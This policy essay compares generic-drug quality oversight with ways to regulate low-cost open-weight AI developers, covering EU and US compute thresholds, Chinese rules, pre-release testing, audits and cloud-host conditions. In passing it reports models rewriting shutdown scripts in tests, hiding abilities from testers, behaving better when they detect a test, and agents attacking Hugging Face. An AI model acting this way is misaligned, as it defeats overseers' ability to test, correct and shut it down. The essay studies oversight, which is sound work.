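Some American senators want labels to show where each drug was made. Their CLEAR LABELS Act passed a Senate committee by 21 votes to 1 in July 2026, according to the Senate Aging Committee's *Chairman Rick Scott, Ranking Member Kirsten Gillibrand Applaud Senate HELP Committee Passage*. By September a much weaker version was waiting for a vote of the full Senate. Roy's *A Clear Watering Down* (2026) reports that senators had removed a code identifying the factory and given companies five years to comply, instead of as little as one under the original bill. Some lawmakers feared that the stricter version would raise prices and reveal the exact locations of important factories.

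Losing the factory code matters more than the delay, because the code would let researchers and hospitals look up a plant's inspection record. India makes about half of the generics used in the United States (Nixdorf, Cenziper and colleagues, 2026, *We Know Where Our Food and Clothes Are Made*). A label that says only "India" covers both excellent and terrible factories, so it could lead buyers to avoid good Indian makers without helping them spot bad ones.

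None of these American projects has produced good evidence that buyers pay more for quality. Kaiser's certification requirement comes closest, but requiring a certificate is different from paying more for it. China's hospitals pay much less than before, and prices in Hyderabad fell.

### When a buyer's standard works

A buyer needs enough purchasing power to make passing its test worthwhile for drug makers. China's public hospitals and the Global Fund have enough, since a maker that fails their tests loses a large market. Kaiser serves 12.7 million people, about 4% of Americans, so a maker that dislikes its requirements can sell to other buyers. Smaller buyers could overcome this problem by agreeing on one standard, and the military's ratings might help if hospitals adopted them too.

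The test must also be hard to fake. Vitarine and Ranbaxy passed bioequivalence tests with the original drug disguised as their own, and China's evaluation would be open to the same trick if regulators relied on the maker's own samples and data. Testing pills bought from ordinary pharmacies is safer, because the maker would have to improve everything it sells to pass. Repeated testing also matters, because a company can make one excellent batch for a trial and worse ones later.

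Finally, the price has to cover the cost of certification and of maintaining quality afterwards. Suppose a company spends 4 million yuan to get a tablet certified and then wins an order for 500 million tablets at 0.03 yuan each, or 15 million yuan in total. If careful production costs 0.02 yuan a tablet, or 10 million in total, the company makes a profit of 1 million. At 0.025 yuan a tablet, it would lose 1.5 million, so a careful company that expected this price would not apply. A company that planned to cut its production costs to 0.015 yuan a tablet after certification would still make 1 million at that price.

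A low price is therefore most dangerous when the buyer tests only once. China can reduce the danger by testing the winning bidders' tablets throughout each contract, refusing bids below a realistic cost of production, or both. The US military could go further by paying extra for drugs with green ratings, which would show whether makers improve when a large buyer rewards them.

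## Which oversight mechanisms would work on fast-follower AI developers?

Outside testing before a developer releases a model's weights would probably do the most to raise standards among fast followers, because other kinds of oversight mostly come too late once people have downloaded the model. Published comparative tests would be the easiest to arrange, since anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. Western laws mostly place their most demanding requirements on developers with very high compute use or revenue, and fast followers often have neither.

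### How far the comparison with generic drugs holds

Cheap AI models are sold under the same conditions that kept bad generic drugs on the market. Buyers cannot see how carefully a company worked, the evidence comes from the seller, many sellers are abroad, and they compete largely on price. A regulator who reads a developer's own biology results is in much the same position as an FDA reviewer who read Ranbaxy's stability data. So far, though, the main complaint about fast followers is that they publish too little, not that they publish false results.

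Drug inspectors also have a rulebook, called good manufacturing practice, but AI has no settled equivalent. An inspector at DeepSeek could check whether staff had followed the company's release policy, but would have little basis for judging whether the policy was strict enough. The European Union's code of practice is the nearest thing to a common standard. Developers may follow it or show in another adequate way that they meet the law, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

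Each follower's model needs its own safety tests. A generic drug can rely on the brand's clinical trials because it delivers the same ingredient in nearly the same amount, but a follower's model can differ from a leader's in ways that affect safety. GLM-5.2, for example, matched an older OpenAI model overall but was much more willing than American models to answer sensitive biology questions.

Much of the harm from AI also falls on people who never bought the product. A hospital that chooses a better drug helps its own patients, but a bank makes nobody much safer by choosing a model that refuses to help with biological weapons, because a terrorist will choose a different model. Tools that work through buyers should therefore do less for AI safety than they did for drugs, except where the buyer is at risk.

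Timing also matters more for AI than for drugs, because a developer can't recall released weights the way a drug maker can recall a bad batch. A drug factory that improves after nine years of investigation will still make better pills for future patients, but by then an AI model will be obsolete and any damage will have been done.

But AI models are easier to check than drugs in some ways. Vitarine fooled the FDA by putting a rival's drug in its own capsules. An open-weight developer could not easily submit one model for testing and release another, because a tester can calculate a hash of the model file, a short code that changes if the file changes. If the released file has the same hash, it is the model the tester examined. Outsiders can also repeat the tests on their own computers, whereas a bioequivalence trial needs volunteers and blood samples.

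### Which developers Western laws cover

European and American laws use the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. The table lists the thresholds above which the strictest requirements apply.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Largest fine | Where V3 and Z.ai stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or of models the European Commission designates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | V3 used about a third of this amount |
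| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned over $500 million the year before | $1 million per violation | V3 used about a thirtieth of this amount, and Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as in California |

The European limit comes from the AI Act (European Commission guidelines, 2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's limits, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the fines in both states. Companies that pass the American compute limit but not the revenue limit have lighter duties. Only companies that pass both limits must publish and follow a safety framework.

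We estimate that training V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This assumes six operations for each parameter the model uses on each training token, or 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion.

Newer models have probably crossed the European limit of 10²⁵ operations. At V3's efficiency, that many operations would take about 8.1 million chip-hours and cost $16 million, a small sum for companies that have raised billions. A cluster of 10,000 of the same chips would finish in 34 days. Kimi K3 is a likely example, because Moonshot concentrated on scaling up the first stage of its training. The American limit is ten times higher, so reaching it would take the same cluster about 11 months and cost $162 million. A follower with more or better chips could reach it, but it is much less likely that one already has.

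Some followers may also have passed the American revenue limit of $500 million a year. Huxiu estimates that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together earn about $2 billion a year, and Z.ai was earning at a rate of roughly $270 million a year in the first half of 2026. If both figures are right, at least one of DeepSeek and Moonshot must be over the limit. That company would still avoid the heaviest American duties unless it had also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

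Compute is an especially poor measure of danger for fast followers, because they specialise in getting the same abilities from less of it. New York came close to addressing this. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the law, as first signed in December 2025, also covered models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million. California had no such clause, and New York seems to have dropped its own when it aligned its definitions with California's in March 2026. Even that clause would have missed very cheap copies, since V3's listed training costs were only slightly above $5 million.

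### Europe's new powers

The EU's AI law is the most likely to affect fast followers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, wherever the developer is based. It can fine a company merely for refusing to provide information, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The fines could hurt a small company. A €15 million fine would be about 16% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, while California's maximum for one violation would be less than 1%. But a fine might be difficult to collect from a company with no European assets.

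The AI Act exempts open-weight developers from some requirements, but not if their models pose "systemic risk," which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the European Commission and take steps to make the models safe and secure. A follower that crosses the threshold therefore goes from light regulation to the strictest kind. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give developers until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, comply with the general rules.

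On 24 August the EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. More than 30 companies received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The EU's technology commissioner did not name the companies to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). There are far fewer than 30 frontier developers, so the recipients may well include some fast followers.

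The European rules still leave several ways out:

- Developers estimate their own compute, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the guidelines allow a 30% margin of error. A developer that had used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations could report 0.9 × 10²⁵ and fall below the limit.
- A developer outside Europe can clearly exclude European use. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europe, that company takes on the developer's duties, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. It would have to answer for a model that it didn't train.
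- Someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the original training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). R1 and its forerunner took only about 5% of V3's chip-hours, and removing a model's safeguards can take much less.

The Commission can close the first gap by designating a model that falls below the limit. It could do so whenever a follower's model has the same dangerous abilities as one the law already covers.

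### What China requires

Only China can reliably stop a Chinese company from releasing model weights. Its regulators already review AI services before the public can use them. During inspections, they collect information on training data, algorithms and safety controls, according to Compliance Week. But the rules focus on services and exempt research and open-sourcing, according to a *Science* article by Chinese legal and industry experts, summarised in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. DeepSeek's downloadable weights can therefore avoid the official scrutiny that its chatbot gets. The experts, one of whom works for DeepSeek, suggested more caution with frontier models.

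In September 2026, TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The framework recognises the main problem with open weights, which is that people can remove the safeguards and nobody can update every copy. It also warns about models that rewrite shutdown scripts (as DeepSeek V4 Pro did in tests), hide their abilities from testers or carry out cyberattacks on their own.

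However, the framework is guidance, and it calls promoting innovation the first priority. In an interview published by 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the Chinese legal scholar Wen Yuheng said that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That gives developers some reason to follow it, but it does not require them to pass a biology test before releasing weights. An AI clause added to China's Cybersecurity Law in 2025 created no binding duties for developers either.

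China could go further by adding to its existing filing process. Compliance Week describes possible additions, such as disclosure of advanced hacking abilities and tighter control over changes after retraining. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that Chinese regulators have the authority and capacity to enforce European-style rules, since they already enforce very demanding rules on content. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more doubtful, because no body in China is clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. Both could be right. Regulators have the authority, but their experience checking chatbots' political answers does little to prepare them to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

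### The White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The companies have since agreed to some deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company must set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By the end of January, they must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

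The accord covers no low-cost followers, but it does cover Meta and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, so it might improve safety work at the well-funded latecomers. Microsoft and Amazon, which could use their large cloud services to set conditions for other companies' models, did not sign.

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the laboratories that tested generic drugs. Contract terms can reduce this conflict, as in DeepSeek's agreement with Concordia AI. The accord would be stronger if it required similar terms and publication of the results.

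### Testing models before release

Drug makers had the strongest reason to improve when they had to pass an outside check to win large orders. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that lets a developer sell in a market only after an independent tester has examined the exact model file it plans to release.

For open-weight models, the tester should also remove the safeguards and try retraining the model, since criminals can do both. If the model is still too weak to cause serious harm, the developer can release the weights. If it becomes dangerous, better refusals will not solve the problem, so the developer should keep the weights private and offer the model through a monitored service.

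Testing need not take long. The British and American institutes published their first results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch. A June 2026 executive order encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. A required 30-day test would put a follower seven months behind the frontier instead of six. The follower would dislike the delay, but it would do little damage to its business if its closest rivals had to wait too.

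The Commission has enough power to impose something similar. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Recalling an open-weight model would only stop lawful businesses from offering it. The threat could still change how a developer that wanted European customers behaved before release, but a company that earned little in Europe could ignore it.

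China could require the test directly, and it has some reason to, because anyone can use a Chinese open-weight model to attack Chinese computers. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most advanced models. Such limits would keep the models from foreign criminals, but also from foreign researchers and customers, and would not require any safety testing.

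Even a compulsory test could fail if the model recognised that it was being tested and behaved better than usual. The pass mark is also hard to set. If each model were compared only with those already available, every release would make the next one easier to approve, which is also the weakness of DeepSeek's policy. A fixed limit is safer, such as a limit on how much a model improves a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task.

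The rule should apply to models with dangerous abilities, however much compute they used. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed something close to this for China. They want a permanent centre to assess open-source models and sort them into three tiers by capability and how widely they could spread, according to another issue of AI Safety in China. They don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

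### Surprise checks of test records

Europe's strictest duties for AI developers depend on what the developers report about themselves. In November 2026, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check those claims, including figures for compute and evaluation results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their letter.

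An inspector could arrive without notice, ask for the raw records of a test (every question and answer, the time, and the hash of the model), and repeat a random sample. If a developer had falsified 5% of its recorded answers, repeating 60 of them would give the inspector about a 95% chance of including at least one false answer. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the developer would also have to record the settings needed to reproduce each answer.

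Outsiders can already repeat published tests on an open-weight model without visiting the developer. Surprise checks would be more useful for what can't be learned from the weights, such as how much compute the developer used, whether staff raised concerns, and whether the developer ran a test repeatedly and reported only the best result.

Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains that the AI Office can demand documents and request access to models. But these requests come with a deadline, and a company could tidy its records before then, as some Indian drug factories did before announced inspections. European officials also can't inspect an office in Hangzhou. Chinese regulators can, but they would need staff who understand the tests. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement even in Europe.

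### Protecting insiders

Insiders exposed the fraud at Ranbaxy and GVK. Staff at AI developers could expose misconduct too, because they would know if their company had skipped a test or ignored an alarming result. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations.

The channel gives little protection to an engineer in China, whose employer could still find out and retaliate. At a small company, only a few people may know about a particular test, so even an anonymous report could reveal its source. Chinese authorities would have to protect such staff, and reporting to a foreign government could be especially risky.

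Rewards might persuade some people to take the risk of informing. If the EU paid informants the 15% to 25% that they often receive under American law for exposing fraud against the government, a €15 million fine would earn an informant €2.25 million to €3.75 million. Large rewards could also attract weak or malicious accusations, so investigators would need other evidence before they acted.

Whistleblowers also need a broken rule or a false statement to report, so they become more useful once companies publish specific rules. Until December 2026, an employee who thought DeepSeek tested too little could not have pointed to a published release rule that the company had broken. Its new policy promises an assessment before release, so staff could now reveal that the company had skipped it.

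### Conditions set by cloud hosts and large buyers

Many businesses use open-weight models through a cloud company or an online marketplace rather than on their own machines. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* cites a Mozilla report finding that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. A few cloud companies and marketplaces could therefore influence many fast followers by refusing to list models that lack published test results.

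Hosts can also add their own protection, such as the guardrails that made DeepSeek V4 Pro safer in Concordia AI's tests. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including what an agent has permission to do. Hosts and customers often control those permissions.

China's AI Industry Alliance is already working mainly through cloud providers to make AI agents safer, collecting good practices from them and running security tests. It began this work in response to OpenClaw, an agent that spread rapidly in China, but cloud providers could also set conditions for models.

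Competition between hosts is the main obstacle. Suppose a proper test costs $1 million and would be worth $300,000 to each of ten hosts. The total benefit would be $3 million, but no host would pay for the test alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it. If they split the cost, each would pay $100,000. A common standard would also stop developers from moving to the least demanding host.

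Some hosts also sell their own models, so they could use safety as an excuse to exclude a cheaper rival. Google has a reason to be harder on DeepSeek than on Gemini, and Alibaba has a reason to be lenient with Qwen. Someone other than the hosts should therefore design the safety test, and hosts should apply it to their own models too.

Large buyers, such as governments and banks, could add similar conditions to their contracts. They would mostly ask for things that protect themselves, such as models that resist hijacking. Neither hosts nor buyers can do much about a criminal who runs a downloaded model privately, so their conditions would protect legitimate users better than the public.

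### Publishing comparative tests

American hospitals struggle to choose better generic drugs partly because the FDA does not name the factories it has scored. AI testers should name the models they score. CAICT's new benchmark covers deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse, but CAICT usually does not name the models it tests. Its tests for the first half of 2026 also covered only some of these risks.

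CAISI names the models it tests, and it doesn't need permission to examine open weights. But it has no power over releases, and its agreements with American developers are voluntary. Asia Society notes reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI published results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month, so any pause was short or incomplete. Still, a rating system based on CAISI's tests would be fragile, because CAISI depends on politicians' approval.

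Publicity may already have had some effect. American and Chinese institutes published poor results for DeepSeek's or other Chinese models in 2025, and DeepSeek's models became safer during 2026. This is consistent with developers caring about bad results, but the models were also becoming more capable, and DeepSeek may have had other reasons to improve them.

A public ranking could also help criminals find the model with the weakest safeguards. But criminals can find it themselves by trying a few models, while most buyers will never run a biology test. Testers can reduce the danger by publishing scores but keeping the questions and successful attacks private. Secret questions also make it harder for developers to train for the test.

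The results would be more credible if institutes from rival countries tested the same models and published together. Britain and the United States have published joint tests of Kimi K3, but a joint test by CAISI and a Chinese institute would be much harder for either side to dismiss as propaganda. However, hacking tests might be too sensitive for the American and Chinese governments to share.

### Would these rules protect the leaders or hurt research?

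Safety rules can help large companies by adding fixed costs, which are harder for small rivals to afford. Leading American companies have been urging governments to strengthen safeguards, and they would gain if the rules drove out cheaper competitors.

The American thresholds, however, favour followers, because they impose duties on the leaders that most followers don't have. A public tester could also charge fees in proportion to revenue. If it tested 20 models a year at $2 million each and recovered the $40 million from developers with a combined revenue of about $100 billion, Z.ai's share would be about $42,000, based on its 2025 revenue. The leaders would pay nearly all the rest, so the law would have to prevent them from choosing the tester or withholding the money, as it does with the fees that generic drug makers pay the FDA.

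The objection about research is stronger. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the platform's investigators first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. They used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting it.

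A rule that applied only to the most dangerous models would not affect most open research. Researchers who need the strongest models could get access through approved institutions, as MiniMax has arranged for some of M4's abilities. That would be slower and less fair than a free download, and whoever approved the institutions could exclude critics or foreigners. An independent body should therefore decide who gets access, and researchers should have a right to appeal its decisions.

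Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep powerful models from criminals when similar ones are freely available elsewhere. This is a good argument against rules that cover only American companies, but a weaker one against testing followers' models too, because even a few months' delay gives defenders time to fix the flaws that a new model can find. Stoica also questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI. Pre-release testing could increase that concentration if the strongest models had to stay on their developers' servers, so the case for withholding a model's weights depends on evidence that the model is dangerous.
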